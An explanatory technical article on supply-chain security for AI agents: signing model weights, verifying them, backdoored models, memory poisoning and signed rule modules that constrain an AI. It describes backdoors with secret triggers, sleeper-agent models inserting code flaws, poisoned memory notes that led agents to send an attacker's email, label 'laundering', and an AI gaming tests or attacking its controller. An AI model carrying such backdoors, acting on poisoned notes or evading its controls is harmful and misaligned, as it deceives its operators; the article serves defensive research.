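This matters because many companies download their weights from someone else. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), he describes accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer "Llama" models but don't belong to Meta, Llama's developer. He also mentions interns who altered other interns' saved weights, so that training resumed from a damaged copy.

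### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) dates from June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers a whole folder. The signing tool works in three steps:

1. It computes the digest of every file in the folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
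2. It writes a list of file names and digests.
3. It signs the list, and saves the list and the signature together in a separate file.

According to the documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool checks a model by verifying the signature on the list of file hashes, hashing the files again and comparing the results with the list. The tool compares the entire lists, so an added file causes a mismatch just as an altered one does.

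The verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. If the signer uses a plain key pair, which OMS allows, the verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. A certificate makes this easier, because an authority the verifier already trusts has signed a statement of who owns the key.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep a private key. The signer logs in with an account at a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the signature in a public log where entries can be added but not changed. The verifier specifies the expected account and login provider, and the verification tool checks that the log contains the signature.

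Sigstore doesn't rely on a long-lived signing key of the kind stolen from MSI. A thief could still take over a signer's account and sign as its owner. The log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the false signature visible, so Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for entries they didn't make. An impostor can also use his own account to put a valid signature on a fake Llama model. The verifier will detect the fake only if they check that the signature is Meta's.

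### Many signatures, few checks

The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer together. Elsewhere in its documentation, however, NVIDIA calls signing every model an "eventual goal", so the "Signed" badge is the way to tell whether a particular model is signed. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a more automatic arrangement tried by Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Kaggle's upload tool signs each model under the uploader's account, and the site then verifies the signature and displays the result.

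Checking signatures is less common. Engineers routinely verify the packages that contain ordinary server software, but with AI models they "almost never do", according to the abstract of the talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (DevConf.CZ, June 2026). NVIDIA's serving software, NIM, automatically compares the checksums of the files it downloads, but users have to verify the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the steps, which are to find the right version, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the OMS tool.

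Those instructions have two weak points. The user checks a copy downloaded for that purpose, so the operator must make sure that the server loads the same files. The user also fetches the certificate from the online service behind the catalogue, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company should therefore keep a copy of the certificate that it has confirmed independently of that service.

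Maruseac wants programs such as PyTorch, which many developers use to run models, to refuse any model whose signature fails verification. In July 2026, he still described this as a possible future.

### Hashing 140 gigabytes

Some operators skip the check because it takes time. Each step of a standard hash function depends on the result of the one before, so extra processor cores don't speed it up unless the tool hashes parts of the file separately.

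*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run anyway. Each GPU thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes. The threads then combine the digests in pairs until one remains, as in the hash trees that protect a start-up partition. The paper compares an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core AMD processor. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has about 1.6 billion weights and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the AMD processor.

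Sentry's fastest GPU method was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the highest figure for the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which OMS commonly uses, the GPU methods were only 1.1 to 30 times as fast, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry also copies the private key into the GPU's memory when it signs, so the key loses the protection of being kept offline. Checking a model doesn't create this risk.

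Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to hash 100 GB, and possibly tens of minutes for a model close to 1 TB. Their method for Intel's Xe GPUs is meant to reduce minutes to seconds. They also claim a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 TB per second, the lower end of the speeds they give for GPU memory.

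They argue that checking the weights on the GPU is more secure as well as faster. If the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker with access to memory can alter them in between. Checking on the GPU leaves less opportunity for this. But for the hardware to prove that the check ran without tampering, their design needs TDX Connect, an Intel technology they list as a future capability.

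An operator who downloads weights over a network may not need a GPU to hash them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed downloads on a rented server with an eight-core virtual processor and a fairly slow disk.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash the data as it arrives | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
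| Download everything, then hash it | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes, for the larger file, mostly because 140 GB had to be read back from the disk. With a much faster disk and network, the processor might become the bottleneck, which would make a GPU more useful.

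### Weights that arrive after the last check

A company can sign its model weights and verify the signature on its software package at every start, yet still run weights it hasn't checked. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes can check the signature on a program's package before starting the program. But KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, usually keeps the weights out of the package because they are large and change at different times from the program. A small helper program downloads the weights after Kubernetes has approved the start.

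The approved settings give the helper only an address, and whoever controls the storage can change the weights stored there. Kliukovkin examined four ways to deliver weights in KServe, and two have this problem. The other two put the weights in a separate package, which Kubernetes can identify by its digest and check in advance, though current checking tools need extra configuration for one of them.

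Packaging can also save time. A machine that had already stored a 140 GB package could start another copy of the model in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes for a fresh download, but the first delivery took about twice as long as a plain download. Kliukovkin wrote KServe's new packaging code himself, but he has published his test programs and data so that others can repeat the comparison.

For weights that remain in ordinary storage, Kliukovkin proposes that the download helper do the check. The operator would give it an expected digest, a required signer, or both, and the model would not start if the check failed or the signature was missing. A softer setting would only issue a warning, and he says operators should use it temporarily and never count it as protection. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote.

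If the operator specifies only the required signer, an older model from the same company would still pass the check, like the replayed version 6 of the rules file. The operator therefore has to specify the model's name and version too. The helper also checks the weights only once. Another program with write access to the same storage area could change them afterwards, and restarting only the model server doesn't repeat the check.

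### Quantised weights

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised weights, which someone has converted to lower precision to save memory. Converting from 16 bits per weight to about 4 reduces a file to less than a third of its size. The conversion also changes nearly every byte, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches the file.

The person who quantised the model can sign the new file. That signature shows who made the file, but not that they made it faithfully from the signed original. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

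Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to GGUF, although the original weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148. All 198 lacked a description of the build environment (the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings), and GGUF has no field for it.

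Such settings can matter because computers round their results. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if it rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. A compiler can produce code that rounds at either point, and a tiny difference can change which 4-bit value the conversion program stores.

In a trial on four collections that did describe their inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the description alone. They then supplied details the publishers hadn't recorded, namely the rounding setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on the x86 processors found in most PCs, and five of eight on ARM processors.

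Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a list of every input, including the digests of the original weights and the calibration data, so that anyone could repeat the work. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested and worsened the model's prediction of text by only 0.06%. They insist on an exact match because a test that allows small differences, though easier to pass, can miss deliberate changes. An exact match gives no protection if the original weights were malicious.

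The company with the software agent can avoid most of this work by verifying the original weights, quantising them on its own build machine, and signing the result with its own key.

### Signed weights with unsigned templates

A model's output depends on the files around it as well as its weights. A template turns the user's request into the text the model receives, a settings file controls how the model generates its answer, and a script may edit the answer before anyone sees it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested fifteen language and image-reading models and found that changes to these files could alter what users saw while the weights stayed the same. A signature that covers only the weights would remain valid after such changes.

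The remedy is to sign and verify the entire release. OMS can already do this because it covers any file in the signed folder, but it can't cover a template that the company adds later and stores somewhere else. Arif and colleagues also propose a small program that checks the template code each time the model runs and records its behaviour.

OpenSSF plans to extend signing to data sets and to the instruction files that agents read, such as `AGENTS.md`. Maruseac expects this to need few changes, because the tool treats a model as a collection of files. The software agent's operator can add the digests of the weights, templates and settings to the signed list that already ties the core module to the rules.

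### What happens when the model learns?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, such as a company's own source code. This changes the weights, so the old signature no longer matches them, whether the change improved the model or sabotaged it.

The operator can **freeze the weights**. The signature then stays valid, and the agent can only learn by keeping notes in its memory. This is the simplest choice for the software agent, whose permissions already prevent anything that runs during a job from changing the weights. However, the agent may repeat mistakes that training could correct.

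Or the operator can **sign each update**. This is practical once a month, but the employees who sign will find weights harder to check than the rules file. They can compare version 8 of the rules with version 7 line by line, but comparing two sets of weights shows billions of small numerical differences. They have to rely on tests of the new model and records of how it was trained. Signing automatically after every training run would remove even that human judgment, because the training machine would sign whatever it produced.

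Some techniques make updates easier to track. Sentry can record a separate digest for each layer of the network, so if only the last few layers were supposed to change, an auditor can confirm that the others didn't. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and stores what the model learns in further training in a small additional file, so the publisher's signature on the original remains valid. The company signs the additional file and also has to sign the combination, since even a small file may change the model's behaviour considerably.

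Finally, the operator can **leave the weights unsigned** and sign only the core module and the rules. The model can then learn continuously, but the operator can't detect tampering with the weights by checking a signature. The core module must therefore limit the agent's actions however the weights change.

### A correctly signed backdoor

Even if the company solves all these problems and runs exactly the weights that a supplier signed, the supplier may have trained a backdoor into them, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Maruseac says that a user can discover a malicious model only by running it, but in some cases even running it won't reveal the problem.

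Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier paid to train a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". With a secret key, the supplier can slightly alter any application to get the answer he wants.

Their first theorem concerns a customer who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the network. For any classifier *h*, the supplier can build a backdoored version *h*′ such that no efficient method of choosing inputs has more than a negligible chance of finding one on which *h* and *h*′ disagree. The backdoor activates when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, so finding a trigger without the supplier's key amounts to forging a signature. The theorem assumes only that secure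 digital signatures exist, which anyone relying on signed weights already assumes.

A customer who can inspect *h*′ might notice that it contains a signature check. The second theorem covers customers who can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method in which the supplier generates the first layer at random and trains only the next layer. A dishonest supplier draws the first layer from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, then trains the next layer as usual. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained honestly, assuming that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. This problem is related to the one behind the signature scheme ML-DSA.

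The second theorem shows a limit on what records of training can establish, though it doesn't cover the large language models of 2026, whose developers train all the layers. OpenSSF wants future signatures to include statements about which data and processes produced a model. In the theorem's example, a statement that the supplier ran the right program on the right data would be true, even though the supplier cheated in choosing the random numbers.

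Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to build a network whose backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. As a defense, they suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This can work if the trigger is a small change to the input and the correct answer doesn't depend on small changes. It is hard to apply to a coding agent, because changing one character in a program can reverse its meaning.

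Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a way to neutralise some backdoors without detecting them, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of the input, so that

> *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for every *r*. The user doesn't ask the untrusted model *h* about *x*, which might contain a trigger. She picks a random *r* and computes *h*(*x* + *r*) − *h*(*r*). If all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so an attacker who chose *x* has no influence over either. If *h* is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. With five independent choices of *r*, the chance that most of the results are wrong is below one in 10,000.

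The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but it depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and certain other functions with a simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in correct bug fixes.

Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor that a signature check misses. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But a company can't rule it out by checking a signature, so it should review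 the code its software agent writes as carefully when the model's weights are signed as when they aren't.

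## Can signatures protect a memory that the AI itself writes?

If the company freezes the weights, its software agent can learn only by keeping notes in memory. The notes are useful because they change how the agent behaves in later jobs, so an attacker who gets a false note into memory can also change the agent's behavior. The core module, the weights and the rules may all pass their signature checks even though the agent behaves differently from the week before.

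Ordinary software keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes. Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent uses natural language as input, program logic and a means of communication. Sharma (2026) writes in *SMSR* that attackers use the same route by which an agent stores useful notes. An earlier attack called MINJA used only ordinary queries and got false notes into agents' memories about 98% of the time.

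### Signing an entry

The core module does the writing, so it can sign each note in four steps:

1. It builds a record containing the text, the writer (the agent, a user or a tool), the time, and the scope, such as the customer or project the note concerns.
2. It hashes the record and signs the digest with a key that the model's process can't use.
3. It stores the record with its signature.
4. When a later job retrieves the note, it hashes the record again and checks the signature with the writer's public key. If the check fails, it drops the note before the model sees it.

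The signed record has to include the scope. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine note that it is safe to erase the test database and attach it to the live database.

Sharma tested a similar check on an assistant that answers questions about company policy, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. The assistant ran on a live model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the 15 scenarios included a false policy. The server protected notes with a MAC over the text, session and time.

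| How the false note got in | Attack success with no defence | With a content filter | With the MAC check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly to the database | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% |
| Through an ordinary session | 93–100% | not tested | 93–100% |

The check stops an intruder who bypasses the core module, but not a user who tells the assistant something false, because the server gives the false note a valid tag.

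For those notes Sharma adds a vote. The system finds 20 relevant notes, answers the question five times using five randomly chosen notes each time, and returns the majority verdict. A single false note among the 20 appears in a given run with probability 5/20, so the chance that it appears in at least three of the five runs is

> 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But with three false notes among 20, the bound rises to 68%. In a smaller memory with ten genuine notes and three false ones, the attack succeeded in 92.7% of trials. The vote also requires five answers per question and a judge that can tell a malicious answer from a correct one. Telling them apart is hard if the memory is the only written record of the company's policy.

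### Chaining the entries

Separate signatures don't reveal that an entry is missing. An append-only log can reveal it by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

> *h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n* followed by *h*ₙ₋₁)

If an attacker removes or edits entry 40, every hash from *h*₄₀ onwards changes. The attacker could recompute them all, so the core module has to sign the latest hash and keep a copy somewhere the attacker can't write. That copy also reveals if someone has cut the log short. The first 90 entries of a 100-entry log form a consistent chain, but its last hash doesn't match the copy.

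Many systems use a hash tree instead, like the one that protects a start-up partition. Checking one entry out of 1,024 then takes about ten hashes. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logs that record certificates issued to websites.

### A false statement with valid signatures

Suppose the software agent is investigating a crash and finds a web page about `sheetread`, a library the company uses to open spreadsheets. The page falsely claims that the developers have abandoned `sheetread` and that `sheetread-ng` is the official replacement. The attacker wrote both the page and the new library. The agent summarizes the page in a note: "`sheetread` is abandoned. Use `sheetread-ng`." The core module records the agent as the writer, signs the note and adds it to the log.

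Three weeks later, a customer reports a bug in spreadsheet imports. The core module retrieves the note. Its signature is valid and the log is complete, so the model reads the note and includes the attacker's library in its draft.

No check failed, but a valid signature doesn't make the note true. Signing may even have made matters worse, because the note now looks like something the agent found out for itself and doesn't refer to the web page.

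### Recording where a note came from

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory designed for an agent that writes its own entries. The design assumes that an attacker knows exactly how it works and controls web pages or documents the agent reads, or tools it uses, but can't steal signing keys, alter the program that runs the agent or change the weights. Every party that may write to memory has its own key pair. The machine running the agent keeps a register of the public keys, and it may hold private keys for the agent and others.

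When the agent writes a note, MemLineage also records its "parents", the items that were in the model's input at the time. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the note. Each item also has a trust label, from 0 for the user's own statements to 3 for outside material such as web pages. The new note takes the worst label among the parents that influenced it enough:

> label(note) = highest label among parents with weight > τ

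The threshold τ is configurable. In the example, the web page has label 3, so the summary gets label 3 even though the agent signed it. If the agent later writes a migration plan based on the summary, the plan also gets label 3. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy, and it works across sessions because the label is part of the signed record.

On retrieval, MemLineage verifies the signature, confirms that the entry is in the log, and gives the model the text between markers that state the entry's label. If the model then requests a sensitive action, such as running code or sending money, a program checks the labels of the notes that supplied the action's details. The program can refuse the action, ask the user, replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source, or remove the untrusted notes and let the model try again. The agent could still mention `sheetread-ng` in an answer, but it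 couldn't install it based on that note.

To delete a note, the machine logs a signed "tombstone" containing the note's identifier and the reason for the deletion. The original entry stays in the log, so an attacker can't remove history unnoticed.

Ouyang and Hou's main results come from a scripted test with fixed attack texts and no language model. The attacks included a note signed with an unregistered key, a false note stored under the agent's own key, and a false statement that reached memory through a summary. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first, and the full system stopped all three. These results confirm that the program follows its rules, but not how often the attacks would succeed against a real model.

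The tests on live models were small. In one, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither sent it, though with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never sent the email, even without a defence.

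MemLineage also reports results on six banking tasks from AgentDojo. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in one task, and in all six once the model was instructed to trust records returned by its tools. MemLineage blocked every attack, but with those instructions, the agent completed only two of the six tasks when its bad requests were refused. Replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones raised this to four. The trusted values came from the benchmark's answers, so a company would need an authenticated source of invoices to do the same.

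The added work is small, at about 0.2 milliseconds to store a note and 0.7 to check eight. Producing a log proof may become a problem in a large memory. It took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of entries. A hash tree should allow much slower growth.

### Lost labels and labels that spread too far

MemLineage's guarantee depends on the weights, and nobody can measure exactly how much a web page influenced a sentence. One option is to have a second language model estimate it. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose confidence falls with each summary, giving weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. If τ is 0.3, the label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. The note then becomes fully trusted, which is MemLineage's default for any note without strong parents. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that this is the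 most permissive default for sensitive actions.

Two other scripted attacks got past the default settings. In one, the agent wrote a note without recording the web page as a parent. In the other, the page's weight fell to 0.2 while trusted sources kept high weights. Stricter settings stopped all of these attacks. But one of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parents, and it also blocked a reminder that the user had stored directly.

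The safest way to avoid losing labels is to count everything in the model's input as a parent, at full weight. Labels then spread as low integrity levels do under the low-water-mark policy, so reading one web page gives label 3 to every later note in that session. A rule that refuses sensitive actions whenever untrusted text is present would soon refuse nearly all of them. In a scripted comparison, such a rule refused all 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Checking the source of each value separately allowed nine of the 13 and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

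*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls the loss of a label "laundering" and tests it on live models. Summarising a statement can launder it, and so can having a trusted tool repeat it, as when a company search tool returns text from a customer's upload. The paper proposes TMA-NM, in which a trusted monitor labels each item by the channel it arrived on. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received such text. The table compares TMA-NM with an imitation of MemLineage on three models.

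| Treatment of notes with unclear origin | Attacks that succeeded through a summary | Attacks that succeeded through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed despite unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage imitation, trust them | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| MemLineage imitation, distrust them | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemLineage, because its simplest setting counts every retrieved item as a parent and would keep the label in a summary. But it shows that changing the default can't make up for a missing record. Judging notes by their content did no better. When a language model scored each note for malice, a threshold loose enough to allow every legitimate action let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks, and one strict enough to stop every attack also blocked all legitimate work.

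In a larger test with eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. That zero rate follows mostly from the design, as with other fixed rules. It holds only if the monitor labels each channel correctly, so an attacker who takes over a trusted tool can still store false statements under a trusted label.

TMA-NM also controls only actions with consequences, such as payments, and false notes continued to influence the models' answers. The software agent could still tell a developer that `sheetread` is abandoned, and she might install the replacement herself.

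### Correcting a note without erasing it

MemLineage fixes a note's label when the agent writes it. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory in which later experience changes how readily the system retrieves a note, and a signature records each change. Saidi considers attackers who send forged or repeated requests, edit the database directly or plant false passages, as well as honest users who are mistaken.

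Agents have their own signing keys, but only a system identity called the housekeeper can authorise a change in a note's weight. The text of the note never changes. If *s* is the number of times the note helped minus the number of times it did harm, the new weight is

> *w*′ = *w* × *e*^(0.2 tanh *s*), kept between 0.1 and 3

Suppose the note about `sheetread-ng` starts at weight 1. If it leads to a failed build, its weight falls to 0.86, and a second failure lowers it to 0.71. Reaching the minimum would take twelve failures in a row, so this is a slow way to correct a dangerous note.

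When the housekeeper changes a note's weight, it signs the old and new weights, the note's identifier and a hash that links the change to the note's history. If an attacker edits the weight in the database, it no longer matches the last signed change. When the system retrieves notes, it verifies their history and issues a signed receipt listing the notes it returned and their order.

MutMem cannot delete individual notes. A mistaken change is reversed by adding another. The only way to delete anything is to erase the entire store offline, after a person types an exact confirmation. This design preserves evidence of an attack, but a company that had to erase one customer's personal data would have to erase everyone's.

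In scripted tests of the signatures, the system rejected direct edits, signatures copied from another note or company, and changes that would have split a note's history in two. It also detected altered records, signatures and weights. Each signed change took about 5 milliseconds and slightly under a kilobyte of storage.

Saidi then tested false content on a live model, GPT-5.5, with 100 questions and five planted passages for each. All 500 passages entered the memory with valid signatures. A quality filter rejected 1,120 attempts to save genuine material but none of the planted passages. A detector later labelled all 500 as likely poison, and the housekeeper signed the labels. When the search did not use these labels, planted passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions, and the model answered 40% correctly. When the search used them, none appeared and accuracy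 rose to 65%.

That improvement came from the detector, which Saidi had tuned on the same 100 questions. It looks for several passages from one session that begin with the same unusual phrase, so it would miss a single note like the one about `sheetread`. The signatures make the detector's judgments traceable and reversible, but Saidi points out that a record's integrity doesn't make it true. MutMem also doesn't protect against a stolen housekeeper key.

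### What the remedies cost

**Separating memories by source** adds little overhead. The core module can use the signed scope to keep notes from one customer's bug reports out of other customers' jobs. It could also put notes from the web in a store that jobs with release rights can't access. But the agent then can't apply what it learned on one side of the boundary to work on the other. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, an extreme version that withheld all stored notes blocked all three attacks, but also all four legitimate tasks.

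**Barring low-trust notes from sensitive actions** still lets the agent use them for everything else. TMA-NM's check takes about a microsecond and doesn't call a model. The drawback is that a user has to confirm every legitimate sensitive action that is based only on untrusted notes. This is probably the best default for the software agent, since most of its work is reading and drafting, and a developer already approves each release.

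**Having a person promote a note** to trusted memory reduces those interruptions. Without any way to promote information, the share of ordinary tasks completed in the TMA-NM tests fell from 96% to 77%. But to approve the note about `sheetread`, the reviewer would need to see that it came from an unknown web page and then check the library's own site. Thirty such requests a day would encourage her to approve notes without checking them. TMA-NM also lets two independent parties support a note, which saves her time if the company has two trusted sources for the fact.

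**Restoring an earlier state** adds almost no overhead until something goes wrong. Returning the agent's memory to its state the day before it read the false page would discard three weeks of good notes. If the record of parents is complete, the operator can instead remove only the false note and those derived from it. The operator should sign the restored version as a new one, as with the rules file, to block replays of an old copy. Restoring the memory won't remove `sheetread-ng` from software that customers have already installed.

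## What has been proved about AI systems that learn behind signed rules?

An operator can't rule out false notes in an agent's memory or a backdoor in its weights, so the limits on the agent's actions need to hold whatever it has learned. Two groups of researchers claim to have proved that such limits are possible. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts a signed rule module between an AI and the machine it controls. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn freely while a signed file sets an upper limit on what it may do. Both proofs are short, and their results depend mostly on their assumptions.

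### A rule module between the AI and the brakes

The main example in *Governable AI* is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer, and a second computer, the controller, has the only connections to the sensors, steering, motor and brakes. The AI sends commands to the controller, where a rule enforcement module compares each one with the signed rules and the current state of the car. If the AI commands a turn that is too sharp at the current speed, the module substitutes the sharpest safe turn. It can instead do nothing, or return an error so that the AI tries again.

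Traffic experts, not programmers, write the rules in something close to ordinary language. An interpreter in the module translates them into a restricted formal language without recursion or randomness. The module accepts new rules only with a valid signature, which comes from an offline terminal and may require several people, as with the software agent's rules file.

Wang and colleagues make three assumptions:

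- **H1:** The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- **H3:** People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the controlled system from threatening society.

Within these limits, they assume that the AI wants a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", which includes having the source code of every component and being able to find every flaw in it.

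### From a signed file to a safe command

Let *c* be any command from the AI and *s* the current state of the car. In slightly simplified form, the proof has four steps:

1. The controller loads a module only if its hash matches the signed one. If nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same hash, the module it loads is the one the developers signed.
2. By the same argument, the rules in force are the rules *q* that the authorities signed.
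3. The module turns every command *c* into a corrected command, rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*).
4. For every *c* and *s*, rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) is an acceptable command in state *s*.

The car therefore receives only acceptable commands, whatever the AI sends.

Cryptography supports the first two steps, which establish that the controller has loaded the right files. Step 3 assumes that the module contains no errors. Step 4 restates H3 in symbols, so the proof assumes that the rules are safe instead of showing it. H3 also assumes only that adequate rules exist, whereas the proof requires that the people in charge have found and signed them. Wang and colleagues call the completeness of the rules "not a technical issue" and leave it out of their analysis.

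H3 is fairly plausible for driving, where many dangers are easy to measure. But rules about speed, steering and distance from obstacles might still let the AI stop on a railway crossing. The software agent's operator would want a rule against code with hidden flaws, and nobody knows how to write that rule as a decision tree.

Step 3 is most convincing if the module is very small. If a command consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for the steering, motor and brakes, there are 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible commands. A computer could test all of them against a given state of the car in minutes. But Wang and colleagues also want an interpreter for near-ordinary language and suggest building the module from general-purpose rule engines such as Drools. Both make the module more convenient but much harder to check completely.

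### Infinite intelligence on finite computers

The proof holds only if the AI's "infinite intelligence" excludes unlimited computing power. Each public key has exactly one matching private key, as the proof assumes, so an AI that could try every key would find the right one and could sign any rules. It could also find two files with the same hash. The proof treats every file's hash as unique, but some files must share one because there are more possible files than 32-byte hashes.

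Wang and colleagues reply that finding a 256-bit key by trial would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even with a 128-core processor for each of the world's 8 billion people. This argument relies on limited computing power, so the result covers an AI that has all information except the keys and has to run on realistic computers. It also assumes that no shortcut lets the AI avoid the search.

The argument has another weak step, because a start-up check doesn't remove flaws already in the signed code, such as the core module's mistake with long file names described earlier. Wang and colleagues list nine ways to attack the design and argue that it blocks them all. In one, the AI tries to control the brakes directly. To do this, it would have to break the controller's operating system, which decides which programs may use the ports. They consider the operating system safe because a TPM protects its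 start-up, and they say the trusted platform can protect itself.

This gap is worse under the threat model, in which the AI knows about every such flaw. The AI also writes the messages the controller reads, so it can trigger some of these flaws. Closing the gap would require a proof that covers all the software those messages can reach. The prototype runs on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A controller that accepted a few numbers over a simple cable and had no general-purpose operating system would fit the proof much better.

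### A test with GPT-4o-mini

Wang and colleagues tested the module on route planning, with GPT-4o-mini having to cross grids that contained impassable squares. They generated ten random maps of each size and tested each map ten times.

| Size of map | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When GPT-4o-mini chose an impassable square, the module rejected the move and returned the reason, and the model tried again until it chose a legal one. This tests error filtering but not resistance to attack, because the model was not trying to bypass the module.

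The module doesn't fully explain the 100% either. Rejecting illegal moves keeps the traveller off impassable squares, but the model still has to find the destination, and it had feedback and repeated attempts to help. A malicious model could obey every rule and never reach the destination by moving the traveller back and forth between two legal squares.

In separate tests, Linux refused to run an altered module or open an altered rules file. It also stopped other programs from using the port that controls the machinery. These results confirm that standard security tools work as intended. However, the published port check identifies the port by its file name, so it works only if nobody can reach the same port under another name.

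### A ceiling that learning can't raise

Qin and colleagues designed their system for software agents that have to write and run programs. The operator writes a file that states the agent's purpose, what it must never do and its authority ceiling, which is the most it may do regardless of what it learns. The system computes a hash of this file at every start, and anyone can recompute it. The weights, memory and learned skills are outside the file, so the agent can change all of them without changing the hash.

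A gate classifies each proposed action by its effect, instead of by the agent's description, and compares it with the ceiling. If the agent describes an edit as a bug fix but the edit rewrites a test, the gate treats it as a change to the test. A gate that relied on the description would let the edit through.

Qin and colleagues represent an effect as a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of authority, such as reading secrets or changing tests. They represent the ceiling the same way. An action is within the ceiling if its row has no "yes" where the ceiling has "no".

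Their first theorem requires that nothing the agent learns can write to the operator's file, the gate or the stored signatures. This is the same condition that the access matrix sets for the rules and the core module. Then, over a run with *n* checks,

> Pr[an executed action exceeds the ceiling] ≤ δₐ(*n*) + δᵢₘₚₗ + δₕₐₛₕ

The terms on the right cover the ways the protection can fail:

- δₐ(*n*) is the chance that the checker underestimates an action's effect at least once in *n* checks.
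- δᵢₘₚₗ is the chance that something gets round the gate, for instance through a flaw in the operating system.
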